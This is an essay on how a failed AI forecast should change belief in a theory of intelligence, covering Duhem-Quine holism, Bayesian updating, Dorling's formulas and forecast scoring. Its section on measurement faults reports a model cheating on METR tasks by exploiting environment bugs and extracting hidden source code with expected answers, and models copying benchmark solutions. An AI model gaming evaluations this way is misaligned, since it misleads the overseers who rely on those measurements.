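# What a failed forecast about AI should change in a theory of intelligence

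## What does a forecast about AI test?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what machines will or will not be able to do, usually by some date or under some condition. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, estimated that machines would reach a 30% pass rate on his conversational test by 2000. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic, wrote in 1965 that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reviews several such forecasts. It judges the Dartmouth plan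 reasonable for its time but very wrong, and Dreyfus an outsider who was often right but pushed his claims too far.

Many forecasts about AI rest on a theory of what intelligence is or how machines could acquire it. When such a forecast fails, anyone who holds the theory has to decide what to give up, which depends on what the forecast was testing. Here, a forecast means a dated or conditional claim about an observable outcome, with a stated or implied probability.

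### The parts of a forecast

Some forecasts about AI have the form "no program of kind K will do task X by year Y". For example, K might be programs that apply hand-written rules, and X might be translating a novel well enough to satisfy professional translators. The forecaster believes that understanding language takes experience of the world, which such rules cannot supply. This belief is her core theory, meaning the general claims about intelligence that she would be most reluctant to give up.

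The core theory has no bearing on novels until she adds an auxiliary assumption, a further claim that connects the theory to this forecast. She assumes that no program can translate a novel acceptably without understanding it, unless it has a billion or more rules to cover nearly every case. She also needs an input, meaning a factual quantity. Here it is the number of rules programmers will write by year Y, which she puts at a few million at most. The forecast also depends on chance, so she cannot be certain of it, because some team may stumble on a trick that nobody could have foreseen. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 forecast that only a generally intelligent program would beat every human at chess had a similar structure.

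Now suppose that by year Y a program of kind K has translated the novel. The forecaster had reasoned that if her core theory, her auxiliary assumption and her input were all true, such a program would very probably not appear. So at least one of the three is false, or something improbable happened. Logic alone does not determine which of the three, if any, she should drop.

### Duhem's point and Quine's

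Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, only a group of them. A failed experiment shows that at least one hypothesis in the group needs changing, but not which one. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, treats this as a problem of assigning credit and blame. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, separates two claims within the argument. Almost everyone accepts the first, that a single hypothesis does not imply any observation and only a group of statements does. Philosophers have disagreed about the second, that when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which statement in the group is false.

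Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's point from theoretical physics to everything people believe, including geography, mathematics and logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued against the notion that each statement, taken alone, has its own range of experiences that would count for or against it. He concluded that any statement can be "held true come what may" and that none is immune to revision. On Duhem's view, the translated novel calls into question the handful of claims that the forecaster used, whereas on Quine's she could in principle keep them all and revise a law of logic.

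Quine later called this a "needlessly strong statement of holism" and spoke instead of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply an observable effect. (Verhaegh argues that Quine changed only his emphasis.) The smaller cluster is enough for forecasts about AI, because explaining how a program came to translate a novel doesn't require revising logic.

Elliott Sober objects to the claim about blame because scientists do not treat all members of the cluster alike. A pregnancy test, for example, tests whether a woman is pregnant, and neither result gives her a reason to change her mind about how reliable the test is. Checking its reliability would take a different experiment. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that the thesis covers only what logic forces on us, and that there may be other reasonable grounds for choosing what to blame. Duhem similarly wrote that scientists must fall back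 on "good sense". Both sides can be right, and Sober's point affects how the forecaster should interpret her failure. It counts more strongly against her core theory if she had independent evidence that translation needs understanding than if she had merely assumed the link.

Adolf Grünbaum objected that one can blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction only if some replacement for it, together with the core theory, implies what was observed. Astronomers looked for such replacements when they proposed unseen planets to explain odd orbits. They found Neptune this way, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. If there is no replacement, only the core theory is left to revise. One can always produce a replacement by changing what the words mean. For example, the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic survives any evidence if "ordinary buttermilk" comes to mean arsenic. Quine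 conceded in a 1962 letter that his thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. The forecaster could make an equally empty change of meaning by declaring, after the event, that anything able to translate a novel was never a program of kind K.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

With probabilities a person can do better than "at least one of these is wrong", because she can spread the blame by degrees. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how probable the outcome was if the claim is true, divided by how probable it was if the claim is false. The rule is then:

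odds after the outcome = odds before the outcome × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster starts at 75% for her core theory. If the theory is true, she thinks there is still a 10% chance that a hand-written program will translate the novel by year Y, whether through luck, a wrong input or a wrong auxiliary assumption. If the theory is false, she puts the chance at 40%. If the program appears, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 40%, or one quarter, so her odds fall from 3 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%. She now somewhat doubts the theory, but it is far from refuted.

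The result depends on the gap between the two percentages. If they were 30% and 40%, the ratio would be three quarters and she would fall only from 75% to about 69%. If she had thought the translation equally likely whether or not her theory was true, the ratio would be 1 and her odds would not change, even though her forecast failed. A failed forecast bears on a theory only to the extent that the forecast followed from it, and people can make confident forecasts that have little to do with the theories they hold.

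### Extracting a forecast from an argument

Working out which claims follow from which assumptions requires laying out the argument. This is hard with philosophical arguments about AI, because many of them mention nothing observable. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They look for such statements in the argument or, failing that, in the intuitions behind it, and then look for the author's unstated assumptions. One of their examples is an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas.

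*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) argues that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. The argument starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic has a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove the formula, but a person outside the system can see that it is true. Lucas held that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth that a mind can see but the machine cannot produce. Adding that truth to the machine does not help, because the improved machine has a new formula it cannot prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas was right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human,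 but that the argument has met numerous objections.

Very little that anyone could observe depends on whether Lucas was right. He allowed that engineers could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that his argument sets no limits on what intelligent machines can do. This is slightly too strong, because Lucas did argue that no machine can correctly answer its own Gödel question, though he admitted that this limit was niggling and even trivial. He also ruled out any counterexample in advance, which comes close to the buttermilk manoeuvre. If some very complicated artefact did answer its Gödel question correctly, he wrote, it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act".

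Armstrong and colleagues instead consider the intuition that seems to lie behind the argument, that Gödel-like sentences cause real problems for anyone building an AI. From this they extract the weaker forecast that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs. Engineers could check this forecast. They accept that the person who made the argument may disown this version, and they warn against choosing a version because it is easy to defend or refute.

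Armstrong and colleagues also identify a hidden assumption in Lucas's argument. Neither real programs nor people instantly prove everything that follows from what they have been given, so Lucas's contrast works only if a program running on a real machine behaves more like a logically all-knowing formal system than like a human being. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether it does. They claim that this is one of the points on which the two sides really disagree, which is more useful to know than that one side finds the conclusion absurd.

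If engineers build advanced AI and self-reference gives them no trouble, the extracted forecast has failed. But the forecast rested on an intuition about engineering, and hardly at all on the theorem or on Lucas's conclusion about minds. The likelihood ratio for that conclusion therefore stays near 1, and Lucas would have little reason to give it up. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the original paper, Lucas (2003) described the original paper's aim as showing that minds were not Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), which is a different matter from what engineers will find difficult.

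People extracting a forecast from an argument sometimes have to add an assumption of their own. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not understand. He argued that a computer program with perfectly human behaviour would understand no more than he did, but he set no limit on how well such a program could perform. To derive a forecast, Armstrong and colleagues add the assumption that simulating understanding is harder for a system that lacks it. They infer that a team building an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal team writing ordinary programs. If the team writing ordinary programs wins, the obvious claim to doubt is the added assumption, which Searle did not make.

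### The 95 timeline predictions

Many forecasts about AI consist of little more than a date. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduces each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. Armstrong took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it a 50% probability. Of the 95 dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

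Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeats this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this mistake to a misread column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, but they thought it recorded who was an expert. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post of the same title.

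The database had other weaknesses. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, has 65 entries. Its changes included removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. In that version the groups do differ, with a median date, for predictions made since 2000, of 2033 among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) also estimated that public statements are probably biased toward early dates, by less than a decade, and noted that the earlier dataset had ignored predictions that AI would *not* arrive before some date.

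Many of these dates apparently did not come from any theory of intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala found that some forecasters openly relied on feeling. Others argued from Moore's law, the exponential growth of computing hardware. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, found the year when computers would match it, and expected AI then. This argument uses two inputs, the growth rate and the brain estimate, and further assumes that equal computing power will bring equal intelligence. That assumption holds only if AI needs more of the same work and no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for it. If computers grow as expected and the date passes without AI, the growth rate was right, and the brain estimate or the assumption was probably wrong.

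In her correction, Grace notes that Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear in the database at least twice, at least once under "expert authority" and at least once outside that category. She remarks that Kurzweil's date does not vary much whether or not he mentions hardware. He may have relied on the hardware argument each time and sometimes left it out, or he may have chosen the date first. The database does not show which. If a forecaster chose the date first, its failure would reflect on the forecaster's judgement and hardly at all on a theory of intelligence.

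Some later forecasters have made it easier to trace a failed forecast to its source. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts for the date of AGI, going back as far as 2018, along with the outputs of an explicit timelines model from December 2025. If the model's dates turn out wrong, a critic can look for the part of the model that was wrong.

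### Four possible faults

When a forecast that follows from a theory fails, the cause may be chance, an input, an auxiliary assumption, the core theory, or more than one of these. The observed result is the same in every case. If the forecast was that no program would translate a novel, for example, we observe only that a program has translated one. But the different causes call for very different repairs.

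If the forecast failed by chance, the forecaster should keep her assumptions. She should also check, over many forecasts, whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and one miss is weak evidence about it.

If one of the forecaster's inputs was wrong, for example because programmers wrote a billion rules when she had expected a few million, she should correct the number and redo every forecast that used it. She can keep her views about language and understanding.

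A wrong auxiliary assumption has wider consequences. Perhaps a program can translate a novel with a few million rules and no understanding. The core theory survives this, but she can no longer test it by watching translation programs, and other forecasts that relied on the same assumption lose their support. She also needs a new assumption that fits what the program did.

If the core theory was wrong and hand-written rules did produce understanding, she has to revise the theory's general claims and whatever she inferred from them about other tasks, machines and dates.

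## Did the forecast fail, and how much can one failure show?

The forecaster who said no rule-based program would translate a novel can look for the fault in her assumptions only once she knows that a program has done it. Professional translators could judge whether one has. But the outcome of many forecasts about AI is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Such a score can be wrong, and it often depends on choices the forecaster never mentioned.

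### Faults in the measurement

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. It runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

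In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and at more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

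Suppose someone had forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would have a time horizon below 24 hours. The forecast would have come true under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two. Even under the usual rule, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the true value could lie on either side of 24. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

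A forecast of a benchmark score can fail because the benchmark contains faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Given a description of a bug, a model has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The slow rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, may therefore not have meant that the models were reaching a limit. A forecast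 that some model would score 90% could have failed even if the models could fix every bug that the problems described.

The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so each had evidently seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew about a parameter the hidden tests required because it remembered the project's release notes.

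OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check labeled 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers labeled 249 (34%). Some tasks have overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, so good solutions can fail. Others have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The best model failed fewer than 20% of all the tasks, so if the engineers are right, it passed many broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the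 projects' records of past changes.

A benchmark's owner may also change it between the forecast and the outcome. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a score depends on the benchmark's version, the software around the model, the computing budget and the grader as well as on the model. (GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, received two very different scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because the testers ran it in two set-ups.) In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and infrastructure. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But Costa compared seven models across the two versions and found that if one model had twice the time horizon of another on the old version, it had about 2.3 times on the new one. Seven models is a small sample, but if the pattern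 is real, a forecast that extrapolated the old trend would look too cautious on the new version.

When the measurement is unclear, the forecaster should change her mind by less. In the translation example, she started at 75% for her core theory. She would fall to about 43% if a program translated the novel by year Y, and rise to about 82% if none did, because having no translation by then had a 90% chance if her theory was true and a 60% chance if it was false. Suppose a program produces a translation and she thinks it 50% likely that it meets the standard. She should then average 43% and 82%, which gives about 62%.

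### Vague forecasts

Many forecasts are too vague to grade, even with perfect measurements. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The review raises the question of whether a machine that outperformed people at chess would count. If it would, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. If a high-IQ machine has to reason well about most subjects, the forecast failed. Defenders and critics of the forecast can therefore each choose the reading that supports their verdict. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much harder to reinterpret in this way.

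The translation forecast falls in between. "Well enough to satisfy professional translators" does not specify how many translators must approve or whether they may know that a machine did the work. If the forecaster decides these points only after a program appears, she will be tempted to set the standard just above what it achieved. Someone forecasting a benchmark score should likewise specify the version, the tools the model may use and how cheating will be treated. It also helps to agree in advance who will settle disputes and whether the question is void if the benchmark turns out to be broken.

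Vague forecasts often also lack a probability. Open Philanthropy notes that having half of one's predictions come true is a poor record for someone who was 90% sure of each but a good one for someone who was 50% sure.

### Scoring a miss

Once there is a clear outcome and a stated probability, anyone can score the forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define two common scores. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

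Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so a higher score is better. With natural logarithms, forecasts at 90% and 99% score as follows:

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
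|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence is about a fifth worse than one made with 90% confidence on the Brier score, but twice as bad on the logarithmic score. The Brier score is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. If someone says a machine will certainly never do a task, and means a probability of 100%, a single counterexample makes the logarithmic penalty infinite.

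Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If an event happens 60% of the time, someone who always says 90% gets an average Brier score of 0.33, and someone who always says 60% gets 0.24.

This no longer holds exactly when people record some outcomes wrongly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for a method that used an AI search tool to decide what had happened. Suppose 3% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster whose 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time will then appear to miss about 4% of them, and three quarters of those apparent misses will be recording errors. For 90% forecasts, the share is about a fifth. The more confident a failed forecast was, the more it is worth rechecking the outcome before blaming anything else.

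### Bad luck or overconfidence

Suppose a 90% forecast has clearly failed. The forecaster may be well calibrated, so that her "90%" events happen 90% of the time, or overconfident, so that they happen, say, only 60% of the time. A miss has a probability of 10% if she is calibrated and 40% if she is overconfident, so it favours overconfidence by 4 to 1. Someone who had thought it 20% likely that she was overconfident should now think it 50% likely. A hit would have favoured calibration by only 1.5 to 1 (90% against 60%).

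These ratios multiply when the forecasts are independent. Suppose she makes ten forecasts at 90% and misses three. The three misses favour overconfidence by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the seven hits favour calibration by about 17 to 1. Together they favour overconfidence by about 3.75 to 1, which is slightly weaker evidence than a single miss alone. A calibrated forecaster will miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time, and the overconfident one about 83%.

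Critics tend to leave out the hits, which matter as much as the misses. If she misses only one of ten forecasts, the full record favours calibration by nearly 10 to 1. A critic who cites only the miss makes the evidence appear to favour overconfidence by 4 to 1.

Ten forecasts also reveal little about how overconfident someone is. Three misses in ten are about 3.5 times as likely if her true success rate is 80% as if it is 90%, and the ratio is almost the same if her true rate is 60%. So the record gives her some reason to lower her probabilities, but little guidance on how far.

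Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% events happened and none of her 0.5% events did. But her Brier score, for which lower is better, is about 0.85 when added up over the 100 cardinals, compared with 0.99 for the first forecaster. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration together with both scores.

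### Correlated questions

The arithmetic for ten forecasts assumed that they were independent, but forecasts about AI often are not. Suppose that ten 90% forecasts all depend on whether one training method keeps working, and that a calibrated forecaster gives this a 90% chance. All ten will then fail together 10% of the time, compared with one time in ten billion if they were independent. An observer who treats the ten misses as independent will calculate odds of over a million to one in favour of overconfidence, when the correct odds are still 4 to 1. The AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest, may have overlapped in this way.

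Usually the overlap is only partial. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, analyse forecasts of N states in each of T elections. They assume that the forecaster's results for any two states in the same election have a correlation of ρ, and that results from different elections are independent. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of her measured accuracy is:

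σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. If ρ is 0.5, ten states in one election are equivalent to about 1.8 independent tests, and adding more states can't raise that number above two.

Presidential elections are rare, so testing the people who forecast them takes a long time. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Telling a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years. Both figures rest on generous assumptions, including that elections never change in character. Someone with a theory of intelligence can test it faster by making forecasts about unrelated tasks and over different periods. But if the forecasts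 all concern the next few years of language models, they may amount to only a few independent tests.

Forecasts can also share a source of measurement error. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon programme. By his measure of concentration, the collection was equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size. If METR's rule on cheating is too strict, every forecast checked against its time horizons will be wrong in the same direction.

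Correlated questions can make forecasters look better or worse than they are. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about 2025, many of which depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election. If the election is a toss-up, an honest forecaster averages over both results and gets a middling score. A gambler who treats one result as certain has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so is more likely to top a ranking. Similarly, a theorist whose forecasts all came true in one period may have made one correct guess on which the rest depended.

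### Remembering and judging past forecasts

People's memories of their predictions shift towards what happened, which is one form of hindsight bias. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) studied this using President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. According to a book chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people estimated the probabilities of events from a list of 15 before the visits, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember them as higher than they were for events that had happened, and lower for events that had not.

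However, people do not always feel that they saw the result coming. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it. A forecaster can therefore be surprised by a failure and still misremember how confident she was.

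If a forecaster gave a prediction a 90% chance and later recalls giving it 70%, she will calculate a Brier score of 0.49 for the miss instead of 0.81, and she will see less reason to doubt her theory. Fischhoff argued in 1982 that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them are putting their hypotheses to very weak tests and will presumably find little reason to change them. *Hindsight bias*, an essay that recommends writing predictions down, quotes the passage.

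Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything that the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with 20 students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant read that either the man or his physician chose the operation, and that it either succeeded or failed.

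Participants then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Even participants who said outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success, by about 0.64 standard deviations, though the confidence interval for this group was wide (0.21 to 1.08).

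These participants already knew the operation's risk, so they learned nothing new about the decision from its result. With a forecast, nobody knows the true probability, so a miss is some evidence that the forecaster had it wrong. But a critic who concludes from one failed 90% forecast that the reasoning behind it was foolish is probably giving the miss more weight than its likelihood ratio justifies.

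A written record from before the event preserves the forecaster's probability and exact wording, which protects against faulty memory. If she publishes all her forecasts in one place, neither she nor a critic can easily pick out the ones that suit them. Such a record does less to prevent outcome bias, since Aiyer and colleagues' participants had the relevant facts and still judged by the result. It works better to have someone assess the forecaster's reasoning before the outcome is known. She should also write down beforehand how probable the outcome would be if her core theory were false, because the likelihood ratio depends on that number and she could easily adjust it afterwards to protect the theory.

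## How is blame divided between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions?

Suppose a program of hand-written rules has clearly translated a novel, and the forecaster was right about how many rules programmers would write. Then the error is in her core theory about understanding, her auxiliary assumption that translation requires understanding, or both, because together they ruled out this outcome.

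The two claims cannot both be true. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to lower her confidence in each, if she can say how probable the outcome was under each combination of the claims being true or false. The standard version of this calculation comes from the philosopher Jon Dorling, who applied it in 1979 to a case from the history of astronomy. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he reduced it to two short formulas.

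### Dorling's two formulas

Let T be the core theory, H the auxiliary assumption, and E the outcome that the two together ruled out. Dorling assumes that T and H are independent before the outcome is known, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. He also assumes that if H is false, E is equally probable whether T is true or false. The rationale is that H connected the theory to the outcome, so without H the theory gives no particular reason to expect or doubt E.

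Only the ratios between the probabilities of E affect the result, so we can set the probability of E to 1 whenever H is false. The only number left to fill in is the rival share, r, which is the probability of E if T is false and H is true. It measures how much of the belief in T's rivals belongs to theories that predict E even when H is true.

If T is true, E can happen only if H is false. If T is false, E can happen either way:

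P(E if T is true) = P(not-H)

P(E if T is false) = r × P(H) + P(not-H)

The likelihood ratio for T is the first line divided by the second. Dividing both by P(not-H) turns it into 1 / (1 + r × odds on H), which gives the first formula:

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + r × odds on H)

If H is true, E can happen only if T is false and some rival produces it, which has a probability of r × P(not-T). If H is false, the probability of E is 1. The second formula is therefore:

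new odds on H = r × P(not-T) × old odds on H

Dorling's main example starts with P(T) = 0.9 and P(H) = 0.6, or odds of 9 and 1.5. With r = 0.02, the odds on T fall to 9/1.03, or about 8.74, and the odds on H fall to 0.003. The table shows what happens to each combination of the two claims at this value of r and two larger ones.

| | Before E | After E, r = 0.02 | After E, r = 0.5 | After E, r = 1 |
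|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and H both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.36 | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.783 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| T and H both false | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.087 |

Because E rules out T and H both being true, the second row also gives the new probability of T, and the third row gives the new probability of H. With r = 0.02, the probability of T barely changes and H is almost certainly false. Even with r = 1, the probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.783.

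T's higher starting probability explains why it comes off better when r is 1, but not when r is 0.02. Suppose we swap the starting values, so that T has 0.6 and H has 0.9. When r is 1, T falls to 0.130 and H only to 0.783. When r is 0.02, T falls only to 0.56 while H falls to 0.067, so H takes nearly all the blame even though it started out much more probable.

The reason is that H can now be true only if T is false and one of T's rivals produced the outcome. If hardly any rival could have produced it, H is almost certainly false, however probable it seemed before. And if H is false, the outcome is not evidence for or against T, so T's probability stays close to its starting value. Dorling at first thought his result required the gap between the starting probabilities, but he later concluded that the gap plays a minor role and that the success or failure of the rivals matters far more.

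### The acceleration of the Moon

The figures 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02 are Dorling's estimates of what a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer believed. Observations showed that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the observed rate, and astronomers regarded this as a triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment.

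Here T is Newton's theory, and H is the assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers kept T and gave up H. Tidal friction was one of several influences that might change the rotation. If the Earth turns more slowly, each day is longer, so the Moon travels further along its orbit in a day and appears to accelerate.

Dorling argues that this apparent dogmatism was rational because Newton's rivals did no better. Most of the serious rivals had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, and any such theory implies that there should be no long-term acceleration of this kind. Some others, such as theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed, did imply an acceleration but tended to make it far too large. Dorling gave 2% of the total belief in Newton's rivals to theories that would produce an effect of about the right size, and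 thought this generous.

Dorling's figures also explain why Laplace's apparent success had impressed people so much more than its loss disturbed them. Dorling gave a theory a 1 in 20 chance of matching the observed rate by luck, since it had to get the direction right and the size to within 10%. This factor multiplies every term in the calculation and cancels out when the prediction fails, but it doesn't cancel when the prediction succeeds, because Newton's theory and H together made the match certain while almost all the alternatives left it to luck. On these figures, a genuine success would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, whereas the failure divided them by 1.03.

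Dorling thought that social scientists could not usually defend their theories this way, because a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result is generally easy to find. His main example is Karl Marx's forecast that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Marx could have blamed an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how little power workers had. But he needed to be nearly certain of that assumption to forecast a revolution, and most rival theories made rising living standards close to certain. If someone gave Marx's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.95, and r was 1, the failure would lower the theory's probability to 0.31.

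Dorling's other example is from Sigmund Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular way. The parents denied it. A Freudian can say that they had repressed the memory, but if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, we would expect them to deny it.

### The same calculation for a theory of intelligence

Let T be the forecaster's theory that hand-written rules cannot supply understanding, and H her assumption that translating a novel requires understanding. Suppose she assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. How much the program should trouble her depends on what the other theories of intelligence implied about it.

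Perhaps nearly all of them implied it would fail. One might hold that understanding requires learning, so writing rules by hand is hopeless for a different reason. Another might hold that rules can supply understanding, but only with more rules than any team could write. In that case r is small, and she should conclude that translation does not need understanding and keep her confidence in her theory close to 90%. But suppose a well-regarded school of programmers had argued for years that a few million rules would be enough to understand a novel. Then r might be 0.5 or more, and her confidence would fall to 84% or lower.

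Theories of intelligence probably resemble Dorling's social-science cases more often than they resemble Newton's. People who disagree about what intelligence is tend to disagree about what particular machines will be able to do, so an outcome that surprises one of them often doesn't surprise another. Sometimes no known theory led anyone to expect the outcome, and then r consists entirely of belief in theories that nobody has yet proposed.

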